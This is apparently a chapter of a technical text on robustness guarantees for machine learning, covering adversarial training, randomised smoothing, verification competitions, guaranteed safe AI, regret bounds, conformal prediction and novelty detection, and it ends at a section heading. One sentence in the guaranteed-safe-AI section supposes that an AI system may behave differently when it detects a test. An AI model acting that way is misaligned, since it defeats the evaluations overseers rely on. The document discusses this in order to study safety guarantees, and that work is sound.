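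Multiplying *PRBench*'s noise scores by clean accuracy gives a figure for all test images. At a radius of 0.03, uniform-noise training gets 89 percent of images right both when clean and under at least 99 percent of perturbations, compared with 86 percent for KL-PGD, 85 percent for ERM and 82 percent for PGD. At a radius of 0.12, larger than the perturbations used in training, the average score is 80 percent for PGD, 66 percent for uniform-noise training and 45 percent for ERM. Adversarial training therefore protects better against noise stronger than expected, while uniform-noise training does better if the engineer has the noise level right.

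*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* moves the balance back towards random noise by generating attacked images partly at random and giving slightly less weight to those with the highest losses. A WideResNet trained this way on CIFAR-100 was right under 67 percent of perturbations at a radius of 0.2, compared with 59 percent for PGD training. At a radius of 0.1, the advantage was only 0.2 points. Accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 24 to 17 percent, and the drop was between 5 and 15 points across the four combinations of network and data set. MART, an older adversarial method, came within a point of probabilistic training at the 0.2 radius on the same network, but its clean accuracy was 7 points lower.

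Most of the improvement probably comes from the random search for perturbations, although Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir credit the weights for much of it. Taking out the weights removed 3 of the 8 points gained on one network and none of the 13 gained on ResNet-18. At their example setting, a case whose loss is higher by 10 receives only 1 percent less weight.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

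*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification task in which no classifier can be nearly perfect on clean inputs and also robust to small perturbations. One feature of the input matches the correct label 95 percent of the time, and small perturbations can't reverse it. Many other features are each barely informative but together predict the label almost perfectly, and small perturbations can reverse them all. Any classifier that is 99 percent accurate on clean inputs is at most 19 percent accurate under attack, while a classifier that uses only the first feature is 95 percent accurate on both. More data would not help, because the trade-off is a property of the task.

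Robey and colleagues attribute the difficulty to requiring a classifier to withstand every perturbation. They study two classes whose inputs follow bell curves around opposite centres, with perturbations limited in Euclidean length. Suppose each centre lies 2 standard deviations from the midpoint, perturbations can be up to 1 standard deviation long, and the input has 3,072 dimensions. An attacker can push an input a full standard deviation towards the other class, which raises the lowest achievable error from 2.3 to 15.9 percent. In so many dimensions, however, almost every random perturbation points nearly at right angles to that direction. About 99 percent of them push the input less than 0.042 standard deviations towards the other class, so protecting against 99 percent of perturbations raises the error only to 2.5 percent. Robey and colleagues prove that this extra error vanishes as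 the dimension grows if the classifier may fail on any fixed share of perturbations above zero, but not if it must withstand all of them.

That gap measures how demanding the requirement is, which differs from the loss of clean accuracy. When the two classes are equally common, the same boundary is best with and without the attacker, so clean accuracy doesn't fall. If one class makes up 10 percent of cases, the best boundary against the attacker moves towards the rare class. The clean error then rises from 1.2 to 1.9 percent overall, and from 7 to 18 percent on the rare class. Protection against perturbations can thus make a model worse on a small group, the kind of harm group DRO tries to prevent.

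Other researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to current methods and data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in standard collections and found them large enough that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust at the usual radii. The *PRBench* results are consistent with a shortage of data. Under attack, the PGD-trained network was 25 points more accurate on its training images than on test images, and the gap for TRADES was 16 points. The choice of method also matters, since KL-PGD gained nearly 4 points of clean accuracy over PGD and lost less than 2 points under AutoAttack.

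These positions are compatible, because Tsipras and colleagues prove that some tasks force a trade-off, and the distances between images suggest that standard image recognition may not be such a task. Engineers still have to give up some clean accuracy for protection, because nobody has found a way to train a classifier that matches ERM's clean accuracy and withstands strong attacks.

### A certificate from noise

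An attack that finds nothing proves nothing, because a stronger one might succeed. Randomised smoothing gives a proof by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, run the original network on many noisy copies, and return the most common answer. If that answer has probability p under the noise, with p above one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

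R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Φ is the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

To prove this, consider all networks with the same p and find the one that is easiest to overturn. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, that network gives the winning answer on one side of a flat boundary and a different answer on the other. The input must lie a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary for the noise to leave it on the winning side with probability p. Moving the input a distance r straight towards the boundary lowers that probability to

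Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

which reaches one half when r = R. No other network with the same p changes its majority answer sooner. The proof uses nothing about the network's structure, so it works for networks of any size.

The engineer has to estimate p for each new input by sampling noisy copies of it, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If all the copies get the same label, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 and 95 percent confidence is 0.94 with 100 copies, 1.37 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 100,000.

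The noise also reduces accuracy. A σ of 0.5 is half the full brightness range, and the network has to recognise images despite noise that strong. Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49 percent of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5.

The guarantee is also weaker for the max norm. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so a radius of 1.16 covers changes of only about 5/255 per number. For an image with 150,000 numbers, the same radius covers less than one brightness step (1/255) per number.

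### A certificate from bounds

Verification tools work on the original network and, in their exact form, use no sampling. They bound the values in each layer using the bounds on the previous layer. Most of the networks they handle use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z.

Suppose a small network has one input x between −1 and 1. It gives the right class a score of 0.6 and the wrong class a score of

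f = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

The answer is safe if f always stays below 0.6. The true maximum of f is 0.5, at x = 0.5, and a verifier can establish a sufficient limit in three stages:

1. **Interval bounds.** The first unit is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so f is at most 1. This proves nothing, because it ignores that both units depend on the same x.
2. **Linear bounds.** The first unit is at most (x + 1)/2. The second is at least a(2x − 1) for any slope a between 0 and 1. With a = 1/4 the x terms cancel, and f is at most 0.75.
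3. **Branching.** Split the range at x = 0, where the first unit switches on. Below 0 both units output 0, so f = 0. Above 0 the first unit equals x, and a slope of 1/2 shows that f is at most 0.5. Both halves are below 0.6, which completes the proof.

After enough splits, every unit is linear on each piece, so the calculation is exact and the tool finds either a proof or a counterexample. But n undecided units can require up to 2ⁿ pieces, and the problem is NP-hard in general.

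Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,618 problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored nothing if it ran out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent and combines linear bounds with branching on a graphics processor. It also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

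In 2026, Vibecheck came second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth. Vibecheck is a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built over two months with an AI coding agent. A deliberately simple entry, which tried an attack and then linear bounds without any branching, finished ninth, ahead of four other tools.

The networks in the competition vary widely in size. One set of problems uses 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 5 inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The CIFAR-100 image classifiers have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the time limit is about 100 seconds per problem. Another network has 138 million parameters, but its set has only 18 problems, with 20 minutes allowed for each. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

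Even an exact proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while the running network rounds. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the stated limits slightly, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy its limits exactly, and its output is checked with a fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001 still earns points but can't overrule another tool's proof. Very close to a boundary, the verdict can still depend on how a particular machine rounds.

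### What the certificate leaves out

A norm ball is itself a model of how inputs change. Brightening a whole photograph by 10 percent of the scale changes every pixel value by about 25/255, which is far outside a ball of radius 8/255, though a person would barely notice. Snow on a road sign changes a few regions a great deal, and a new kind of object is not a perturbation of anything in the test set.

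Protection against perturbations limited in one norm can fail against perturbations limited in another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and found that their accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower for the worst result over several norms than for the max norm alone. The most damaging attacks limited the total change over all pixels instead of the change to each one.

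A certificate also shows only that the network's answer stays the same under every perturbation in the ball, not that the answer is correct. If the network calls a twig a stonefly, as Dietterich's insect classifier had to, a verifier can still certify that answer.

Engineers can describe richer changes if they can express them in a few numbers. Rice and colleagues applied their measure to rotations of up to 10 degrees, along with flips, rescaling and cropping. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average loss of 0.45 over these changes, and the worst loss found was 5.6. One set of problems in the verification competition uses an image generator that turns 5 numbers, one of them the distance to a vehicle ahead, into a camera image. The verifier checks the generator together with a second network that judges the image. The 5 numbers cover many realistic images that no norm ball would contain.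 But the proof covers only images that this generator can produce, and a generator trained on clear weather will probably produce no fog.

Certificates are most useful when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe two aircraft, so a verifier can check a rule over a whole range of encounters rather than only for inputs close to one photograph. Attacks on language models are much harder to describe this way, because a harmful rewording needn't be close to the original text in any norm.

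### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proofs from a network's answers to the effects of an AI system on the world. Their proposal has three components:

- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification**, which states the effects that are acceptable.
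- **A verifier**, which produces a proof that others can check that the system meets the specification within the world model.

An ordinary robustness certificate fits this pattern. Its world model is the norm ball, its specification is that the answer must not change, and its verifier calculates the bounds. For the delivery robot with ten crossings, the world model might be that each short way is blocked with probability at most 0.3, and the specification might require an average trip of at most 40 minutes. A verifier can certify taking the short ways, because the average trip is then at most 37 minutes. If a flood raises the probability to 0.5, the average rises to 55 minutes. The proof is still valid under its world model, but that model no longer describes the town.

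One argument for the proposal is that tests can miss situations that a capable system later meets, and that the system may behave differently when it detects a test. A proof covers every situation in the world model. The world model can also represent ignorance, for example with ranges of probabilities instead of single values. Verification does not require understanding the AI system's internals if the verifier can check each plan the system proposes.

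In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, so its strength in the physical world depends on the model and measurements behind it. He argues that nobody has detailed enough models or measurements for the threats that worry people most. For instance, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of the human body that doesn't exist. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the hardware to confirm that it still matches its description. Dietterich's qualification problem supports his objection, since nobody can list every precondition for an action to work.

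Both sides agree that a proof is relative to its world model, but they disagree about whether anyone can build a model broad enough to include what will happen and narrow enough for a useful proof. For two aircraft and 5 numbers, that seems achievable. For a system that acts among people, widening the model to allow for more surprises has the same drawback as a large radius in DRO, because eventually the only plan that satisfies the specification is to do nothing. Vibecheck's second place suggests that AI is making verifiers easier to build, but a better verifier can't add facts missing from the world model.

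A partial answer is to check the world model while the system runs. Suppose the robot finds four of its first five short ways blocked. If the blockage probability were 0.3, that would happen only about 3 percent of the time, so the robot has reason to stop relying on the certificate and take the long ways. The check works here because the robot observes blockages directly and a few late deliveries do little harm while it gathers evidence.

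## Adapting during operation without assuming a distribution

The feedback that lets the delivery robot check its certificate can also support a separate guarantee. A system that learns how each decision turned out can correct itself as it operates, and some correction rules keep its losses within a proven limit for any sequence of events.

### Regret against the best fixed choice

Suppose a system has N options, such as N trained models, and picks one for each of T cases. After each case, it learns every option's loss on that case, a number between 0 and 1. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single option over all T cases.

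The standard way to keep regret small is multiplicative weights, which *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* traces back to the 1950s. In the form given in *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019), it works like this:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. For each case, pick an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. When the losses are known, multiply each option's weight by exp(−η · loss), where η is a step size, and return to step 2.

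Group DRO updates its group weights in the same way but with the sign reversed, because its adversary looks for high losses.

To bound the regret, follow the sum of the weights. It starts at N. If the system's expected loss on a case is l, the update multiplies the sum by at most exp(−ηl + η²/8). After T cases with a total expected loss of L, the sum is therefore at most N · exp(−ηL + η²T/8). It is also at least the weight of the best option, which is exp(−ηL*) if that option's total loss is L*. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

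L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the cost of learning slowly and the second is the cost of overreacting. The best step size, η = √(8 ln N / T), balances them and gives

regret ≤ √(T · ln N / 2)

Gravin, Peres and Sivan proved in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016) that an opponent can force this much regret on the rule. Over 10,000 cases, the regret bound is 59 mistakes, or 0.6 percentage points, with two options and 186 mistakes with 1,000 options. The best step size depends on T, which the engineer may not know. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) describes a version of the rule that adjusts its own step size and remains optimal when an opponent corrupts part of an otherwise stable stream.

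Models A and B illustrate how useful the guarantee is. Suppose 5 percent of the first 5,000 cases are rare, as in training, and 20 percent of the next 5,000 are rare.

| Strategy | Expected mistakes in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Always model A | 1,045 |
| Always model B | 805 |
| Multiplicative weights | at most 864 |
| Model A, then model B from the moment of the change | 760 |

The system stays close to model B without a forecast of the change or a radius. But it cannot match the last row, because regret compares the system only with options held fixed for the whole run. That comparison can be very weak. Suppose one model is wrong on every case in the first half and right on every case in the second, and another model does the opposite. Both make 5,000 mistakes, so a system that also makes 5,000 has no regret, although starting with the second model and switching to the first at the halfway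 point would have avoided them all. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) belongs to a line of work that compares the system with a sequence of options that may change.

Regret is also measured on the cases that arise, even if the system's own actions led to them. If a controller has steered a truck into a ditch, every other action available in the ditch is bad too, so the controller's regret from then on is small. Small regret doesn't ensure good performance if every option does badly. When only rare cases arrive, for example, the benchmark is model B's error rate of 20 percent.

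### Small regret in a stable world, a bound in a hostile one

The √T growth comes from guarding against an opponent. A system can do much better when each option's losses come from a fixed distribution. Researchers have studied this case mostly for the multi-armed bandit, a harder problem in which the system sees only the loss of the option it picked. The robot faces this problem if it must take a short way to find out whether that way is blocked.

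Let K be the number of options and Δ the gap in average loss between the best option and the next best. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, started from two well-known algorithms. UCB1 has regret that grows only like log T in a stable world, but against an opponent its regret can grow in proportion to T. Exp3 keeps regret near √T against an opponent, but in its original version it has regret of that order in a stable world too. They looked for one algorithm that does well in both, without being told which world it is in. Theirs starts out trusting that the world is stable:

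1. It tries the options at random until one looks clearly better.
2. It then mostly uses that option, and tries the others less and less often.
3. After each round it checks that the leader still looks better than the others, but not suspiciously better, and that two different estimates of each option's average agree.
4. If a check fails, it switches for good to a version of Exp3.

Bubeck and Slivkins's algorithm has regret at most of order (K/Δ) · log²T · log K when the reward distributions are fixed, and √(KT) · log^(3/2)T · log K when an adversary chooses the rewards. They called it a theoretical proof of concept.

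Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, got rid of both the switch and the surplus logarithms. Their algorithm keeps an estimated total loss Lᵢ for each option. After each round it adds to the chosen option's total the observed loss divided by the probability of having chosen it, which makes the estimates right on average. In round t it picks option i with probability

4 / (η · (Lᵢ − x))²

where η = 2/√t and x is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a stable world, an option that is worse by Δ per round falls behind by about Δt, so its probability is about 1/(Δ²t). Each try costs Δ on average, and over T rounds the tries add up to a regret of about (log T)/Δ, the best possible rate. An exponential rule such as multiplicative weights would drop a lagging option much faster.

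Zimmert and Seldin proved that regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1 for any sequence. In a stable world with one best option, regret is also at most the sum of (4 ln T + 12)/Δᵢ over the other options, plus smaller terms. The robot's loss is measured in units of 10 minutes, so that it lies between 0 and 1. In these units, the short way beats the long way by 0.11 on average. The table shows the bounds as time lost per crossing.

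| Crossings | Any sequence | Stable world |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 34 s | 30 s |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 s | 0.4 s |

For 1,000 crossings, the bound that holds for any sequence is 1.8 minutes per crossing, more than the 1.1 minutes the short way saves, so it guarantees nothing useful. These algorithms suit systems that make the same kind of decision very many times.

Their bounds also apply to the average over runs. Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof by Auer and Chiang that no algorithm can have both the best rate in a stable world and the best worst-case bound that holds with high probability.

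### Using a forecast without depending on it

Often the system has a forecast, usually from a model trained on past data, and the engineer wants to benefit from it without doing very badly when it is wrong. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) show how to do this for ski rental in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. With hindsight, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of 100 and the number of days. The competitive ratio is the worst-case ratio of the skier's cost to that minimum.

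With no forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. In the worst case, the season ends that day and the skier has paid 199 instead of 100, a ratio of just under 2. Following a forecast blindly is optimal when the forecast is right. But a skier who expects a short season and rents through 10,000 days pays 100 times the optimum, and the ratio keeps growing with the length of the season.

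Kumar and colleagues add a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If the forecast is 100 days or more, the skier buys on day 100λ, and otherwise on day 100/λ. At λ = 0.5 those are days 50 and 200. The outcomes are:

- **Long season forecast, long season.** The skier pays 49 in rent and 100 for the skis, 149 against an optimum of 100.
- **Long season forecast, season ends on day 50.** The skier has again paid 149, but the optimum is 50, so the ratio is 2.98.
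- **Short season forecast, short season.** The skier only rents, which is optimal.
- **Short season forecast, season of 200 days or more.** The skier pays 199 in rent and 100 for the skis, 299 against 100.

The rule therefore costs at most 1.5 times the optimum when the forecast is right and at most 3 times when it is wrong. An algorithm's *consistency*, a best-case guarantee, is its competitive ratio when the forecast is perfect. Its *robustness*, a worst-case guarantee, is its highest competitive ratio over all forecasts. This rule has consistency 1 + λ and robustness 1 + 1/λ.

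| λ | Buying day if forecast is long / short | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 80 / 125 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 50 / 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 / 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

Choosing λ requires a rough estimate of the forecaster's accuracy. If we average the two ratios, the rule beats the no-forecast plan only when the forecast falls on the right side of 100 days more than 1/(1 + λ) of the time. This threshold is about 67 percent at λ = 0.5 and 91 percent at λ = 0.1.

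When the forecast error is small, the ratio stays below the robustness bound, because it is also at most 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ)·OPT), where η is the forecast error and OPT is the optimal cost. If the forecast is 100 days and the season lasts 90, this limit is 1.72 at λ = 0.5, and the skier's actual ratio is 1.66. Choosing the buying day at random also improves the guarantees, giving a consistency of 1.27 and a robustness of 2.61 at λ = 0.5. The best random plan without a forecast guarantees a ratio of 1.58 for any season length.

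Relying on forecasts weakens the worst-case guarantee more in some problems than in others. Kumar and colleagues also schedule jobs of unknown length on one machine, where the best method without forecasts has a ratio of 2. Lowering this ratio to 1.33 for perfect forecasts raises their robustness bound to 8. In both problems, the worst-case bound covers any forecast error but not a change in the problem itself, such as a shop raising its price halfway through the season.

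### Ranges calibrated on past cases

Many systems output a number, such as tomorrow's demand, and their users would like a range that contains the true value a stated share of the time. Conformal prediction builds such ranges around any model. For 90 percent coverage:

1. Set aside 99 cases that the model did not train on.
2. Score each by how far the model's prediction was from the truth.
3. Take the 90th smallest score, s.
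4. For a new case, give the range from the prediction minus s to the prediction plus s.

If the new case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100, so it is at most s with probability 90 percent. This holds even for a bad model, which just gets wide ranges. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) used the same ranking argument to decide when a solver for hard optimisation problems can stop. Stopping early cut solving time by more than 60 percent, with a 95 percent guarantee that the answer is within 0.1 percent of the best, but the guarantee holds only for new problems from the same distribution.

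This is a best-case guarantee. If the model's errors follow a bell curve and double in size, ranges built for 90 percent coverage will contain the true value only 59 percent of the time. The guarantee is also an average over cases, so it can hold while some cases systematically get too little coverage, as *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) points out. In the 80/15/5 mixture, coverage of 95 percent on common cases, 80 percent on less common ones and 40 percent on rare ones averages exactly 90 percent. According to *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), guaranteeing 90 percent coverage for every individual input is impossible without degenerate prediction sets.

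*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes two earlier ways to allow for a shift. One reweights the calibration cases to match the new inputs, which works if the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed and the engineer knows the weights accurately. The other uses a higher percentile to protect against every distribution within a certain radius of the calibration distribution, which the engineer has to choose, as in DRO. If the radius is 0.05 in total variation distance, no probability can differ by more than 5 percentage points, so the 95th percentile gives at least 90 percent coverage for every distribution in the set.

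### Correcting the error rate from feedback

Gibbs and Candès's own method, adaptive conformal inference, estimates the correction from outcomes as they arrive. Let α be the target error rate, here 0.1, and αₜ a working error rate that changes at each step. The range at step t uses the (1 − αₜ) percentile of past scores. Once the truth is known, the method sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and so widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so αₜ can hold steady only if about one range in ten misses.

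The proof takes a few lines. If αₜ falls below 0, the range becomes infinite and cannot miss, so αₜ goes back up. If it rises above 1, the range is empty and must miss, so αₜ comes back down. It therefore never leaves the interval from −γ to 1 + γ. Since its total movement over T steps is γ times the difference between the target number of misses and the actual one,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

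With α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and 10,000 steps, the right-hand side is 0.905/50, or about 1.8 percentage points, so the share of misses must lie between 8.2 and 11.8 percent for any data sequence. After 1,000 steps the margin is 18 points, which is almost no guarantee.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and showed four for which a fixed error rate clearly failed. For Fannie Mae, the fixed version lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage stayed within the variation expected from chance alone.

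### Bad stretches, wide ranges and late outcomes

The guarantee limits only a long-run average, so useless forecasts can meet it. For example, a forecaster can hit a 90 percent target exactly by giving a range that includes every number nine times in ten and an empty range the tenth time.

Misses can also cluster. Starting from αₜ = 0.1 with γ = 0.005, the method can miss 23 times in a row before αₜ drops below 0. Its next range is then infinite, which restores the average but gives the user no information. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) therefore also measures the largest coverage error over any 100 or 250 consecutive steps.

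A larger step reacts faster to change but gives worse results when the data are stable. When El Halabi and Brandt raised the step from 0.001 to 0.128 on simulated stable data, coverage did not improve, and a score that combines the width of the ranges with a penalty for misses got 7 percent worse.

Some of this is unavoidable, as Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. An ideal forecaster whose ranges miss with probability 10 percent will miss about 1,000 times in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 30. A method that holds the count closer to 1,000 than chance would has to keep overriding good ranges. Suppose the error rate after T steps may differ from the target by at most κ/T^β, for a constant κ. For β up to one half, a method can meet this limit on every sequence and still match the rate at which ordinary conformal prediction approaches the ideal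 on stable data. For larger β, the number of steps on which any such method must depart from the ideal grows like T^β. The adaptive method with a fixed step has β = 1, so its coverage keeps fluctuating on stable data.

Gui and colleagues' algorithm uses ordinary conformal ranges unless the next outcome could break the limit. When it could, the algorithm outputs either every possible value, to force a hit, or an empty range, to force a miss. In theory, this gives good guarantees in both the best and worst cases, but the forced ranges are uninformative, and it is still an open question how to keep ranges informative while the data drift.

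Late outcomes weaken the guarantee further. El Halabi and Brandt show that if the true outcome arrives τ steps after the prediction, the method behaves like τ copies, each updating once every τ steps, and the bound grows by a factor of about τ. With a delay of 10 steps, the margin after 10,000 steps is 18 points instead of 1.8, and the longest run of misses from the same start grows from 23 to 230.

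The practical effect of a delay depends on how long old errors remain informative. In simulations where each error resembled the ones before it, fast adaptation narrowed the ranges if the delay was shorter than the time it took for the resemblance to fade. With longer delays, a very small adaptation step was usually best. After abrupt changes, longer delays worsened the temporary loss of coverage.

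Some systems get feedback quickly. The National Academies note that a self-driving car can check its forecast of a pedestrian's path within a few seconds. A hospital that uses a sepsis model waits longer, and if an alert leads to treatment, the hospital may never learn whether the patient would have developed sepsis. Two recent papers address limited feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) lets the system choose when to request the true outcome, and *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers systems that can track only some pending outcomes.

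### Networks that adapt without the right answers

Test-time adaptation updates a network's parameters during operation, using only unlabelled inputs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes methods that prepare for this by adding a label-free task during training from methods that work on any trained network but must rely on weaker signals.

A common signal for adaptation is the network's own confidence. TENT, a widely used method, adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out the class probabilities are. A 60/40 prediction between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and a 99/1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06. Adaptation can therefore lower the entropy by raising the probability of a wrong answer, and a network that assigns every input to the same class with certainty has the lowest possible entropy.

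*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that test-time adaptation methods do very well in mild tests, where each batch of inputs has the same kind of shift and a random mix of classes. When several shifts are mixed together, when batches are very small, or when the mix of classes is uneven, the network can collapse into predicting a single class, especially if the shift is severe. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues note in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) that collapse can bring accuracy close to zero and often goes unnoticed. They regard adaptation as a temporary measure, to be paired with an alarm that signals when the network needs retraining.

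Confidence also becomes less reliable as the shift gets more severe. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) applied TENT to CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption and found that the gap between confidence and accuracy widened steadily as the corruption got worse. No single method is best for every shift, so an engineer who does not know which shift is coming cannot pick the right method in advance. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), methods that adjust a network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, were much stronger on corrupted images than on other shifts, while many methods that did well on the other shifts were only average on corrupted images.

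None of these methods has a guarantee like those for regret or coverage. Zhao's two-worlds argument applies here too, since unlabelled inputs cannot show which answers are right.

If correct answers are available for even a small number of cases, the engineer can keep the original network alongside the adapting one and use multiplicative weights on those cases to choose between them. On 1,000 such cases, this method is expected to make at most 19 more mistakes than the better of the two networks. If the adapting network collapses, the weights shift back to the original.

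## Detecting what was not modelled and switching to a fallback

Choosing between two networks by their recent mistakes helps only if one of them handles the new cases well. When something turns up that no model, ambiguity set or certificate covers, every available option may be bad. The system then has to detect the problem and switch to a fallback, which may be a simpler program, a cautious action such as stopping, or a person.

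The system can check for unmodelled conditions in each input separately or across many inputs. Checking each input separately lets it act before it makes a mistake, but a single input, such as one photograph, provides little evidence. A thousand photographs can show clearly that conditions have changed, but by then the system has already processed them.

### Why a new object gets an old label

Dietterich's insect classifier put twigs into insect categories because its training had divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, one for each category. Dietterich and his colleagues tried rejecting low-confidence images, which would catch any twigs that fell near the boundaries between regions. With the confidence threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the classifier rejected more than 20 percent of the insects from its own categories and accepted more than 20 percent of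 the novel objects.

An anomaly detector is a separate program that scores how unusual an input is, and the system rejects any input that scores above a threshold. Some detectors score an input by its distance to the nearest training case, or by its average distance to the nearest few. Others fit a probability density p to the training inputs and score an input x by −log p(x), which is high where training data were scarce.

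Dietterich's group tested a similar detector on printed letters. They trained it on A and B, then measured how well it distinguished new examples of those letters from the letters C to Z. It did better than a confidence check based on conformal prediction, but at a threshold where it missed fewer than 5 percent of the novel letters, it also rejected 50 percent of the As and Bs.

The distance between two raw images is a poor measure of how similar their content is, because moving an insect slightly to one side changes many of the pixels. Engineers therefore apply detectors to a network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its output. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, reports Garrepalli's test of this on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, 80 known to the network and 20 novel. The area under the curve here measures how often a score ranks a novel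 image as more unusual than a known one, and 0.5 again corresponds to guessing.

| Score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Highest class score, before conversion to probabilities | 0.72 |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 0.68 |
| Highest class probability | 0.67 |
| Isolation forest on the internal features | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbour distances between internal features | 0.44 |

The two detectors that use internal features did no better than guessing. A network learns only the features it needs to tell the known classes apart, and these may not separate a novel object from them. In another experiment, with six known classes and four novel ones, training had moved the known images away from the centre of the feature space. Most novel images stayed near the centre and the others overlapped with known classes, so a method that looks for outliers will miss both groups.

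Dietterich explains why the highest class score does better with the familiarity hypothesis. The network's features respond to patterns typical of the known classes, and a novel object activates fewer of them, so all its class scores tend to be low. An elephant, for example, scores low because its head doesn't match any familiar pattern, and its trunk and tusks don't affect the score. To test this, his group blurred the object in each picture and recorded which features changed. Most of the class score came from features that respond to the presence of parts of the object, as the hypothesis predicts.

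A detector that scores inputs by their familiar features makes predictable errors. It would still accept an elephant with wings as an elephant, because the wings don't lower its score, and it could raise a false alarm for an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree.

Better training improves detection. With carefully trained classifiers, the highest class score reached areas under the curve between 0.73 and 0.91. In 2025 Dietterich reported major improvements from vision models trained on very large and varied image collections, whose features can represent many objects outside the task. In the same talk he warned that "No method can guarantee to detect all novelty".

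### What happens to the alarms when novelty is rare

The value of an alarm depends on how often novel cases occur. Suppose that of 10,000 cases, 100 (1 percent) are novel and 9,900 are known. The table shows the results for several detectors. Its third row assumes that the scores of known and novel cases follow bell curves of equal width, and its last row is hypothetical.

| Detector | Novel cases caught | Novel cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
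|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect classifier (20% error both ways) | 80 | 20 | 1,980 | 3.9% |
| Letter test (5% missed, 50% false alarms) | 95 | 5 | 4,950 | 1.9% |
| Area under the curve of 0.91, 5% missed | 95 | 5 | 3,970 | 2.3% |
| 5% missed, 1% false alarms | 95 | 5 | 99 | 49% |

At the rates in the letter test, a person would have to check 5,045 alarms to find 95 novel cases, about 53 for each one. That is worth doing if missing a case is worse than making 53 checks, as it might be for a tumour. For counting insects, that much checking would defeat the purpose of using a classifier.

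Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector that catches 95 percent of novel cases needs an area under the curve of about 0.998 for half its alarms to be real. If novel cases made up 20 percent of the stream instead of 1 percent, about a third of alarms would be real even with the letter-test detector.

### Detecting a change over many inputs

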